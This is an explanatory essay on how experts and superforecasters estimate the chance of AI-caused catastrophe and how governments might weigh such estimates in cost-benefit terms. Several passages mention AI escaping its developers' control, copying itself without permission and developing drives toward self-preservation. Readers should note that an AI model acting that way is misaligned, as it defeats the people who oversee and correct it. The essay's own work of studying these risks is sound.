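When researchers have no past cases to count and no model they trust, they ask people for estimates, which can differ enormously. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics in the coming century at about 1 in 30, while the median superforecaster in a 2022 exercise put the chance of extinction from engineered pathogens by 2100 at 1 in 10,000. The definitions and dates differ slightly, but not by enough to explain a factor of over 300.

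The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 experts on subjects including AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts over periods of up to about two years. Unlike respondents to the usual surveys of AI researchers, they worked in teams over four stages, revised their forecasts and explained their reasoning, with prizes for good explanations. Because forecasts for 2100 can't be checked for decades, the organisers rewarded participants on questions about dates after 2030 for predicting what the other experts and superforecasters would say.

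Hadshar gives the median forecasts for AI, from about 30 AI experts and 88 superforecasters:

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humans die within five years | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Fewer than 5,000 humans remain | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

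The median expert put the chance of extinction from all causes by 2100 at 6 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 per cent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

Four months of discussion hardly changed either group's forecasts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their existing views, especially on distant questions that would not be settled soon. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried others were. The groups' disagreement was not only about when powerful AI would arrive. In a follow-up survey, the organisers asked them to assume that by 2070 cheap AI systems could fully replace human labour.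 The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent, and the experts' rose from 2 to 6 per cent.

Neither group was a representative sample. According to figures from the full report, quoted by readers discussing the announcement, 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes a strong interest in existential risk, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The phrasing of the questions may also affect the estimates. When the institute surveyed the public, people who answered in odds estimated the risk of extinction to be about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages did. An employee of the institute thought the phrasing would affect the tournament's participants less, but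 the organisers had not tested this.

By 2025 the organisers could check the answers to 38 of the 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 per cent and experts 24.6 per cent. Both groups had been too optimistic about green hydrogen and about capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

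The more accurate forecasters disagreed with one another about extinction, and the correlation between short-run accuracy and views on long-run risk was close to zero. The AI results are a reason to doubt forecasts that relied on slow progress, but they do not show how dangerous fast progress would be.

### The Delphi study

In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can revise their answers over several rounds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 272 AI experts, run in late 2025. The experts rated 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination to weapons, in the areas they knew. For each risk, they divided their probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period to late 2030.

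The experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm if organisations took no further measures specific to AI. The highest figure, 21.5 per cent, was for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. That figure fell to 12 per cent if organisations took "pragmatic" and cost-effective measures, and all 24 risks stayed above 5 per cent. The experts may have had quite different measures in mind from one another, because the organisers deliberately kept the description brief.

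The Delphi study's estimates include harms far smaller than extinction. It counts a harm as catastrophic if it kills more than a million people, costs more than $100 billion, or does comparable damage to something intangible such as democracy, so a financial disaster that killed nobody could qualify. A million deaths is about one person in 8,000 worldwide. The tournament's threshold for catastrophe, the death of a tenth of humanity, is about 800 times higher. The study's 18 risks also overlap, so adding their percentages together would count some harms more than once.

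The results are easier to compare with the Lords committee's finding that a catastrophe was "not likely within three years". The committee's threshold was 1,000 deaths, far below the study's. But a 10 to 20 per cent chance over five years is "highly unlikely" on the probability yardstick, so an official could accept most of the Delphi figures and still call each of these catastrophes unlikely. Saeri and colleagues describe the numbers as a summary of expert belief rather than calibrated frequencies, and they warn that small changes to the definitions could move a risk above or below 10 per cent.

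Figures like these also lose their context when people repeat them. Saeri and colleagues cite the persuasion tournament for a roughly 3 per cent chance of extinction from AI this century, which was the AI experts' median. They leave out the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent.

### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on any of these probabilities for AI. They do not object to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise, but they think a government that restricts what people may do owes them a justification. They also think a forecaster can persuade a sceptic only with comparable past events, a reliable theory, or a good track record.

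Extinction by AI has no comparable past events from which to estimate its chance. Statisticians call a set of similar past cases a reference class, and choosing one always takes judgement. An insurer estimating a driver's risk can use other drivers in the same city. A forecaster who wonders whether Greece will leave the euro can look at earlier withdrawals from international agreements. For extinction by AI, people have suggested the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

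There is also no theory of AI risk comparable to the physics of asteroids. Some researchers estimate when human-level AI will arrive by assuming that it needs as much computation as a human brain, but that assumption is a far weaker basis for a forecast, and it doesn't address whether people could control such an AI. Without past cases or a sound theory, a probability is a guess. In the tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12 per cent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on the chart. When Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons, they found mostly speculation that anybody might offer.

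A forecaster's good record is weak evidence that their estimates of rare events are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of everything. One always reports it. The other reports it too, but never goes below 1 per cent, so a one-in-a-million risk becomes a one-in-a-hundred risk. To be 95 per cent sure of seeing the first forecaster ahead, it would take around 100 million forecasts under the logarithmic score, a common scoring rule, and around a trillion under the Brier score, another common rule. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate remote risks for a whole career without their scores showing it.

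They suspect that forecasters exaggerate the risk, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to study it or take up forecasting. They set aside reasons forecasters might underestimate it, because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions. They would trust superforecasters over AI experts if they had to trust either, but the later check of the tournament weakens this supporting point, since the two groups proved about equally accurate. The check also strengthens their main point, because success on short-run questions did not show whose view of extinction to believe.

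### Deciding without a reliable number

A government that refuses to name a probability still acts as if it had one. Suppose that a programme costs £1 billion and would remove a tenth of the risk of a £100 trillion loss before 2100. Leaving aside any discount for later losses, it is worth its cost if the probability of the loss is above 0.01 per cent:

£1 billion ÷ (0.1 × £100 trillion) = 0.0001

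A minister who rejects the programme because of its cost is implicitly treating the probability as lower than that. Doing nothing is also a choice, so someone has to decide using whatever rough and disputed probabilities are available. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) illustrates this with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after its managers overruled engineers who had warned against the launch. The engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on either.

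This shows that a government cannot avoid making a bet, but not that 3 per cent or 0.38 per cent is a good estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor could also answer that a break-even calculation does not justify restricting people's freedom. However, they also say that restrictions on AI development would probably *increase* existential risk. As a reader replied beneath the essay, uncertainty applies in both directions, and someone who distrusts all estimates of the risk is in a weak position to say which policies raise it.

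*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by an employee of the forecasting platform Metaculus, defends numerical forecasts as a way to hold people to account, because others can then track who predicts AI progress accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree about AI progress, and support forecasts of milestones such as benchmark results or effects on jobs. The dispute is about forecasts of extinction, for which nobody can build up such a track record.

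The two sides come closest to agreeing on how to act when estimates vary widely. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit many possible levels of risk and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The same reader added that the policies should also help if the risk is high. A government can check whether a policy meets these conditions without settling on one estimate. The £1 billion programme breaks even at 0.01 per cent. If the loss is human extinction from AI, both tournament medians for 2100 are well above that, so the disagreement between experts and superforecasters does not affect the decision. Both groups also gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among existential risks, despite their very different estimates of the danger.

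If the programme cost £100 billion for the same benefit, it would break even at a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe. The experts' median estimate would then justify the spending, but the superforecasters' would not. The government would have to decide which estimate to trust or find a cheaper option.

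## Reading expert disagreement about timing

Experts who argue about when AI might cause a catastrophe are often answering different questions. One is when AI with the dangerous capability will exist (arrival). Another is how likely such AI is to cause a catastrophe at some point if it arrives (conditional risk). The third is how long after arrival the catastrophe would come (delay). Someone who expects very powerful AI by 2030 may think it harmless, while someone who expects it in 2080 may think it will probably kill everyone.

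### How the three answers combine

If the delay between arrival and catastrophe is short enough to ignore, the chance of a catastrophe within ten years is the chance of arrival in that time multiplied by the risk of catastrophe given arrival.

| Conditional risk | Total if arrival within ten years has a 20% chance | Total if arrival within ten years has a 70% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.07% |
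| 5% | 1% | 3.5% |
| 10% | 2% | 7% |

If the risk of catastrophe once powerful AI arrives is 5 per cent, raising the chance of arrival from 20 to 70 per cent raises the total risk from 1 to 3.5 per cent. Disagreements about the conditional risk can matter far more. If one expert puts this risk at 0.1 per cent and another at 10 per cent, their totals differ a hundredfold even when they agree on the chance of arrival. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, experts' and superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk still differed sixfold when both groups assumed the same powerful AI by 2070.

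Raising the estimated chance of arrival within the period can make much more difference for someone who thinks arrival is close to impossible than for someone who thinks it is fairly likely. A chance of one in 1,000 can rise a thousandfold, whereas a 20 per cent chance can rise at most fivefold.

Delay determines how much of the risk falls inside the period. The full calculation adds up the contributions from each possible year of arrival, *a*:

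chance of catastrophe by year *T* = sum over *a* of (chance of arrival in year *a* × conditional risk × chance that the delay is no longer than *T* − *a*)

Suppose the AI has a 70 per cent chance of arriving within ten years, spread evenly over the period, and a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe exactly five years after it arrives. Only an arrival in the first five years could then lead to a catastrophe within the ten, so the ten-year risk is 35 per cent × 5 per cent, or 1.75 per cent. Another 1.75 per cent falls in the five years after that. If the delay were 15 years, an assessor could truthfully report no risk for the decade, even though the AI that would cause the catastrophe might exist before the decade was over.

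The chance that AI causes a catastrophe if it arrives can also depend on when it arrives. Early arrival leaves people less time to learn how to control it, so this conditional risk might be 10 per cent for arrival within ten years and 2 per cent for later arrival. If such AI is certain to arrive eventually, raising the chance of arrival within ten years from 20 to 70 per cent raises the risk over all time from 3.6 to 7.6 per cent. If the conditional risk were 5 per cent whenever the AI arrived, the same change would affect when a catastrophe might happen but leave the risk over all time at 5 per cent.

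### What AI researchers expected in 2023

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues ran the largest survey on these questions, gathering answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues the year before. The full results appeared in 2025 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The organisers emailed about 20,000 researchers, offered them $50 each, and kept the invitation vague to avoid attracting mainly people with strong views. About 15 per cent of those with working addresses responded.

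The organisers asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, defining it as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. The organisers fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves. The averaged curve gave a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. The 50 per cent date had been 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey.

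These dates depended heavily on the phrasing. On average, respondents who were given fixed probabilities and asked for the years put a 50 per cent chance 17 years away, while those given fixed years and asked for the probabilities put it 34 years away. A separate group was asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, and their 50 per cent date was 2116. Since an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, the dates for all tasks and all occupations should be close, but they were 69 years apart. The organisers could not explain the gap. One possible cause is that they had first asked this group about particular jobs, including one that the respondent thought would be among the last to be automated. The dates also depend on the method of analysis, because fitting the curves and combining them both require judgement, as Adamczewski (2024)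 points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

The survey's median respondent also estimated a 10 per cent chance that machines vastly better than humans at all professions would exist within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and a 60 per cent chance within 30 years. If a catastrophe would require superintelligence, this gap is part of the delay between human-level AI and disaster.

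AI Impacts, the research group that ran the survey, asked different respondents one of three questions about extinction. The results come from its summary, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

| Event whose probability respondents estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% |
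| AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI might cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than all of them together. Yet the median estimate for extinction through loss of control was twice the median for extinction from AI by any route. Nobody contradicted themselves, because each person saw only one version of the question, but the wording evidently affected the answers.

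None of the three questions specified that powerful AI would arrive, so the answers combine the chance that it arrives with the risk if it does. Nearly all respondents also received a question premised on high-level machine intelligence existing. The median chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction, was again 5 per cent, and the mean was 9 per cent. If extinction by AI requires AI of that kind, assuming its arrival should raise the estimate or leave it unchanged, but the mean was well below 16.2 per cent. Respondents do not seem to have separated the chance of arrival from the risk given arrival, and a reader can't reliably do so from their answers.

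Only 7.6 per cent of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would come. But those who had thought more about the risks gave higher chances of extremely bad outcomes. Respondents who had worked in their field for 20 years or more were somewhat less pessimistic: 48 per cent of them gave such outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance, compared with 58 per cent of all respondents.

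Other groups give very different answers to similar questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group who were, roughly speaking, junior AI professionals. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three-quarters put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10 per cent. Their median forecasts for benchmarks of AI research were mostly accurate. This supports their judgement about short-run progress but is little evidence about the conditional risk.

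Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, put almost the same extinction question to people attending a talk at Harvard, but also told them to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Soares gave the talk, which was about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. The 89 people who answered both before and after had a median estimate of about 50 per cent beforehand, ten times the researchers' figure, and about 70 per cent afterwards. Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates most, while none of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate and two lowered it.

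### Why experts disagree

Experts disagree about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive partly because they define it differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews AGI forecasts for RAND and defines AGI, roughly, as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it.

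Forecasts about AI may refer to when a capability first exists (probably inside the company that developed it), when widely available products use it, or when it measurably affects society. An AI researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into higher productivity across the sector, but ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months.

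AI might cause a catastrophe before it is widely used. A model could help someone design a pathogen, or escape its developers' control, before it had any visible effect on the economy. But the gradual loss of control that the Lords committee described, in which people hand over more and more decisions to AI, would require AI to spread widely first. Someone who expects slow adoption therefore has a reason to expect a long delay before that gradual loss of control, but not before the other two dangers.

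According to Sarma and colleagues, experts who agree on definitions still disagree about three things: whether current methods can reach AGI with more computing power and data or a new approach is needed, how fast AGI would spread through the economy, and how fast AI would improve after reaching human level. If AI can do most AI research, it might compress years of progress into months or weeks. But shortages of hardware, data and theoretical insight might stretch the time between AI that can automate research and superintelligence to a decade or more. The first dispute is about when AGI will arrive and the other two are mostly about delays after that, so a body that settled all three might still not know the conditional risk.

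Forecasters of AGI have a poor record. An analysis of 95 older predictions, which Sarma and colleagues cite, found that experts' predictions looked no different from non-experts' or from past failed ones. Experts also tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead, no matter when they were asked. Sarma and colleagues therefore put little trust in particular dates and more in the shift towards earlier ones, which appears in surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. On Metaculus, for example, the median date moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because forecasters read one another's work and react to the same new models.

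Some recent forecasts have underestimated how fast AI would progress. The AI success at the International Mathematical Olympiad that surprised the forecasting tournament's participants also came more than a decade earlier than other forecasters had predicted, according to Kestin and Soares.

The reasons for disagreement about conditional risk are different. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, about a tenth of those invited. Their answers clustered around two views: that AI is a controllable tool without goals of its own, and that advanced AI is an agent that would develop drives towards self-preservation and control. On the individual statements, 35 per cent agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, and 51 per cent agreed that such drives would emerge.

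Forty-two per cent agreed that AGI was "too far away to be worth worrying about". This is mainly an opinion about when AGI will arrive, but it correlated strongly with respondents' other beliefs. Safety researchers tended to reject both this statement and the one about turning AI off. When AGI arrives has no logical connection to whether it can be turned off, so people may be adopting a whole outlook instead of answering each question separately.

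Forty-three per cent thought that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, but 77 per cent thought that technical researchers should be concerned about them. So at least a fifth agreed with both statements. An expert who calls the risk exaggerated, as the Lords committee did, may still want people to work on it.

Field also found that the least concerned experts knew the least about safety research. For example, 63 per cent had at most heard the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Learning the arguments may make people worry, but people who already worry are also more likely to look them up, and the survey can't separate these explanations. It included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme to which Field belonged.

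### What the statements of 2026 answer

Most of the prominent forecasts made in 2026 are about when AGI will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May that defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms nearly all professionals at most of the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming they do, the experts' median forecast for the year was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039. Superforecasters also gave 80 per cent, with a median year of 2047.

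The experts see an even chance of AGI by 2050 only if it arrives this century, which they consider about 80 per cent likely. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent, rather than 50 per cent. The overall chance by 2039 is roughly 20 per cent.

The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, said in a report published on 23 September that there was a "realistic possibility" of superintelligence within five years. On the probability yardstick, that phrase means at least 40 and less than 50 per cent, but in ordinary English it could mean much less. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, quoted the sentence correctly but opened its story with a "realistic possibility" that humans might *lose control* of such systems within five years, which is a much stronger claim than that the systems might arrive by then. The institute did discuss loss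 of control, warning that AI might devise strategies that institutions could not evaluate and act faster than they could respond, but the quoted passages put no probability or date on this. It also reported a "broad consensus" on "the realistic possibility of catastrophic AI risk", as quoted in Qazinform's *Turing Institute urges action on frontier AI risks*. A risk is already a possibility, so readers cannot work out a probability of catastrophe from that phrase.

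Two co-founders of Google DeepMind expected AGI sooner than the median expert did. *'It's Soon'*, an article in The Free Press Journal in October, reported that Demis Hassabis expected it within two to three years, and by AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. In November, Digg reported that Shane Legg had provisionally put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65 per cent. The researcher Ege Erdil was more cautious in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published the same month. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, and he put the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20 per cent. These forecasts are about different things, so Legg's and Erdil's could both look good if Minimal AGI arrived in 2027 and full automation in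 2040.

In September, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade", in a post quoted in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*. This figure combines the chance that superintelligence arrives, the risk of catastrophe if it does, and the delay between the two. If such a catastrophe requires superintelligence, Hubinger must put both the chance of its arrival within the decade and the conditional risk above 10 per cent. The conditional risk must exceed 11 per cent if the chance of arrival is 90 per cent, and 20 per cent if the chance of arrival is 50 per cent. Critics need to know which combination he has in mind to say where they disagree.

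Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at effectively zero, according to Field. LeCun also argues that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence, because they lack a model of the world and cannot plan. But in October 2024 he wrote that human-level AI "will take several years if not a decade", though he said it could take much longer. That estimate does not rule out arrival within Hubinger's decade. The two men must therefore disagree mostly about the conditional risk, and evidence about the pace of progress would not settle that disagreement.

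Some sceptics reject the question of when AI will become "general". AI may write code like an expert and still fail at simple physical reasoning, so there may never be a single point at which that happens. Sarma and colleagues reply that "better than experts at every task" is still a clear threshold, although uneven progress makes it hard to tell how close anyone is. A risk assessor can avoid the problem by asking when a system will gain particular dangerous abilities, such as copying itself without permission or designing a pathogen, since it could have these without being general. The objection therefore weakens forecasts of AGI more than the case for concern about AI.

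### Interests behind the forecasts

AI companies benefit when investors expect powerful AI soon. Sarma and colleagues describe a circle in which companies predict early arrival and raise and spend enormous sums on that basis, and observers then treat the spending as evidence for early arrival. A company may also spend because it fears falling behind a rival, whatever it believes about when powerful AI will arrive.

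Interests can push estimates of conditional risk either way. A company that wants light regulation gains from a low estimate, but a warning of extinction also implies that its product is extraordinarily powerful. After Hubinger's post, the former minister Darren Jones noted that some people dismissed such talk as "marketing hype" before a stock market listing. Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic with a similar warning, denied that it was a marketing stunt. Hubinger also wrote that the company did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence, meaning to make it reliably do what people intend, and a company is unlikely to advertise that. Outside the companies, safety researchers may find it easier to raise money if the danger seems large. Other AI researchers have reason to hope that their life's work is harmless, and Kestin and Soares suggest that this career choice may lower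 their estimates.

A forecaster's stake in AI is a reason to look for other evidence, but it does not make the forecast wrong. The superforecasters on the 2026 panel have less obvious stakes in AI, and their median for AGI was about two decades later than Hassabis's forecast. That gap might reflect his interests, but it might also reflect what he knows, since people inside AI companies see models that nobody outside has used.

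### Combining the estimates

A committee that hears very different estimates may still need a single number. Suppose that half of the experts put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 per cent and half put it at 10 per cent. The simple average is 5.05 per cent. An alternative is the geometric mean of the odds, where the odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

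odds for 0.1% = 0.001 ÷ 0.999 ≈ 0.0010

odds for 10% = 0.1 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.1111

geometric mean = √(0.0010 × 0.1111) ≈ 0.0105

probability = 0.0105 ÷ 1.0105 ≈ 1.04%

The simple average is right if one group is correct and the committee has no idea which. Each estimate then has a one in two chance of being correct, so the overall risk is the average of 0.1 per cent and 10 per cent, which is 5.05 per cent. The simple average also suits calculations of expected loss, because averaging the expected losses under the two estimates gives the same answer as using the average probability.

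A few extreme answers can dominate a simple average. If 99 experts say 0.1 per cent and one says 99 per cent, the average is about 1.09 per cent, and more than nine-tenths of that comes from the one expert. The geometric mean of the odds gives 0.11 per cent. Using the geometric mean makes sense if the experts are looking at much the same evidence and their estimates scatter around a sensible value, some several times too high and others several times too low. But very low answers can dominate the geometric mean just as very high ones dominate the simple average, and a single estimate of exactly zero makes the combined estimate zero, whatever the other experts think.

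The geometric mean of the odds also gives the same result whether the committee combines the estimates before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose a warning sign appears that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Everyone should multiply their odds by ten, and the geometric mean then also rises tenfold, to a probability of about 9.5 per cent. The simple average gives 34.7 per cent if the committee combines first and 26.8 per cent if the experts update first. These results differ because the warning sign is also evidence about which experts are right. The group that said 10 per cent had more reason to expect the sign, so the committee should now give that group more weight, which raises 26.8 to 34.7 per cent.

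Which average to use for the two groups in this example depends on why they disagree. If they hold rival theories, such as the tool and agent outlooks that Field describes, the simple average is the better summary. There is a stronger case for the geometric mean if they share a theory and differ only in their rough guesses about its numbers.

Averaging experts' estimates of arrival and conditional risk separately can introduce another error. Suppose one group gives a 20 per cent chance of arrival and a conditional risk of 0.1 per cent, and an equally large group gives 70 and 10 per cent. Their total risks are 0.02 and 7 per cent, which average 3.51 per cent. A committee that averages the arrival estimates (45 per cent) and the conditional risks (5.05 per cent) and then multiplies the two averages gets only 2.27 per cent. This figure is lower because the calculation ignores that the people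 who expect AI soon are also the ones who think it dangerous, a pattern that Field's correlations make plausible. The committee should calculate each expert's total risk before averaging.

Following the majority is worse than either way of averaging because it ignores how high the minority's estimates are. If 60 per cent of the experts say 0.1 per cent and 40 per cent say 10, the simple average is 4.06 per cent and the geometric mean of the odds gives 0.65 per cent. The majority view and the median are both 0.1 per cent, and would remain so even if the minority raised their estimate from 10 to 90 per cent. If six of ten engineers inspecting a bridge put the chance of collapse at one in 1,000 and four put it at one in ten, a sensible authority would not open the bridge on a majority vote, but would first ask the four what they had seen.

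## Working out what a small reduction in the risk is worth

Governments put a price on small changes in the risk of death whenever they decide whether to rebuild a dangerous road junction. The same method can value a small reduction in the risk of extinction, even if it counts only people alive now.

### A British example

HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026) is the UK government's guide to weighing the costs and benefits of its own proposals. The standard period for most proposals is ten years, and with few exceptions officials count only the effects on UK residents. To value safety, they multiply the expected number of deaths avoided by the Value of a Prevented Fatality, the British version of the value of a statistical life. This is the value the government places on a small reduction in many people's risk of death, expressed per death avoided, not a price on any particular person's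 life. The Department for Transport publishes the current figure, which is roughly £2 million.

Suppose that extinction has a 0.1 per cent chance of happening within ten years. The UK has about 69 million residents, so:

expected UK deaths = 69 million × 0.1% = 69,000

value of removing the whole risk = 69,000 × £2 million = £138 billion

A programme that removed one hundredth of the risk would reduce each resident's chance of dying in the catastrophe by one in 100,000, which is worth £20 per resident at the official rate. Across the whole population, it would prevent 690 expected deaths and be worth about £1.4 billion. If the benefit came only at the end of the decade, the Treasury's discount rate for effects on life and health would reduce the total to about £1.2 billion.

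If the chance of extinction were only one in a million, removing the whole risk would be worth £138 million, and removing one hundredth of it would be worth £1.4 million, enough to fund a small research team.

This method leaves out most of the people the programme would protect. The world has more than 8 billion inhabitants, so the same programme would prevent over 80,000 expected deaths, fewer than 1 per cent of them British. A country that counts only its own residents will therefore reject many measures whose worldwide benefits would be well worth the cost, unless other countries help pay. The method also leaves out everyone who would have been born later.

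The £1.4 billion is the most the government should pay for the reduction. The actual cost may be higher or lower.

### Jones's model of spending on AI risk

In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) tried to answer both questions together. He began with Covid-19, which carried a risk of death of about 0.3 per cent. Americans responded by cutting back their economic activity, which cost nearly 4 per cent of GDP. Many experts think that the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large, so spending on a similar scale might be reasonable. Jones gave this comparison little weight, because the pandemic was short and nobody had shown that 4 per cent was the right amount.

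His main argument uses the value of a statistical life, which American agencies put at $10 million or more. At $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's yearly GDP per head of about $85,000. Because the payment would protect all of a person's remaining years, it makes sense to spread it over 10 to 20 years, at roughly 5 to 10 per cent of income a year. But this is what people should pay to remove the whole risk for certain, and no programme is certain to do that.

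Jones therefore built a model in which people live through a dangerous period, and at its end AI either kills everyone or does not. During the period, people can spend part of their income to lower the risk. At first he gave no weight to future generations.

| Quantity | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction if nobody spends anything | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| Share of that risk that spending could ever remove | 50% | 0 to 100% |
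| Effectiveness: share of the removable risk that one full year's GDP would eliminate | 50% | 0 to 99% |
| Length of the dangerous period | 10 years | 5 to 20 years |
| Value of a statistical life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |

In the baseline, half of the 1 per cent risk is beyond anyone's control. Spending a year's GDP would halve the rest, lowering the total risk to 0.75 per cent. Spending a second year's GDP would lower it to 0.625 per cent, so each further sum reduces the risk by less.

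The next step is to value the removable risk. A typical American of 40 has about 40 years left to live but will have only 30 when the danger arrives, so Jones reduces the value of a life to $7.5 million. After discounting, this is about 120 times what a person consumes in a year. The removable risk is 0.5 per cent, and 0.5 per cent of 120 is 0.6, so people should be willing to pay 0.6 of a year's GDP to be rid of it. (The model treats consumption and GDP as the same.)

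Any spending at all is worthwhile, approximately, if:

effectiveness × length of the period × willingness to pay > 1

The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, which easily passes the test. Jones's full solution is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years. Halving either the initial risk or the value of a life lowers this to 8.3 per cent.

Nobody knows the true values, so Jones ran 10 million simulations that drew them at random from the ranges in the table. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP a year. It was at least 1 per cent of GDP in 65.1 per cent of the simulations and zero in 33.1 per cent. These results depend on the ranges he chose. Half of the simulations used a risk above 1 per cent, whereas the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction from AI by 2050 at 0.03 per cent.

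The result is also sensitive to the baseline assumptions. If the risk, the removable share or the effectiveness were a fifth as large, the figure of 3 would fall to 0.6 and the best amount to spend would be zero. With a risk of 0.1 per cent, as in the British example, the figure would be 0.3. Both 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent are remote chances, so a government cannot decide whether to spend just by knowing that the chance is remote.

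The model also seems to contain a mistake. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years' GDP, but removing all of the removable risk is worth only 0.6 of a year's GDP. This appears to be because the formula includes ten years of spending in the reduction in risk, but only one year of lost consumption in the cost. If the cost also covers ten years, the 3 in the baseline becomes 0.3 and the best amount to spend is zero. The risk would have to be two or three times higher before any spending was worth its cost, and far fewer of the simulations would support spending 1 per cent of GDP.

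This does not affect the simpler calculation that avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, or show that governments should spend nothing. Jones measures effectiveness by what a whole year's GDP would achieve, and in his formula the first billion dollars has almost the same effect as the next. In reality, some early measures may achieve a lot for little money, and could be worthwhile even if spending several per cent of GDP is not.

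### A package of measures for the United States

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley estimate the value of a particular set of measures. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people and take their probabilities mainly from Toby Ord. For the next century, these are 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17 per cent, or 1.85 per cent a decade if the risk is constant. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's people, on these figures each American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

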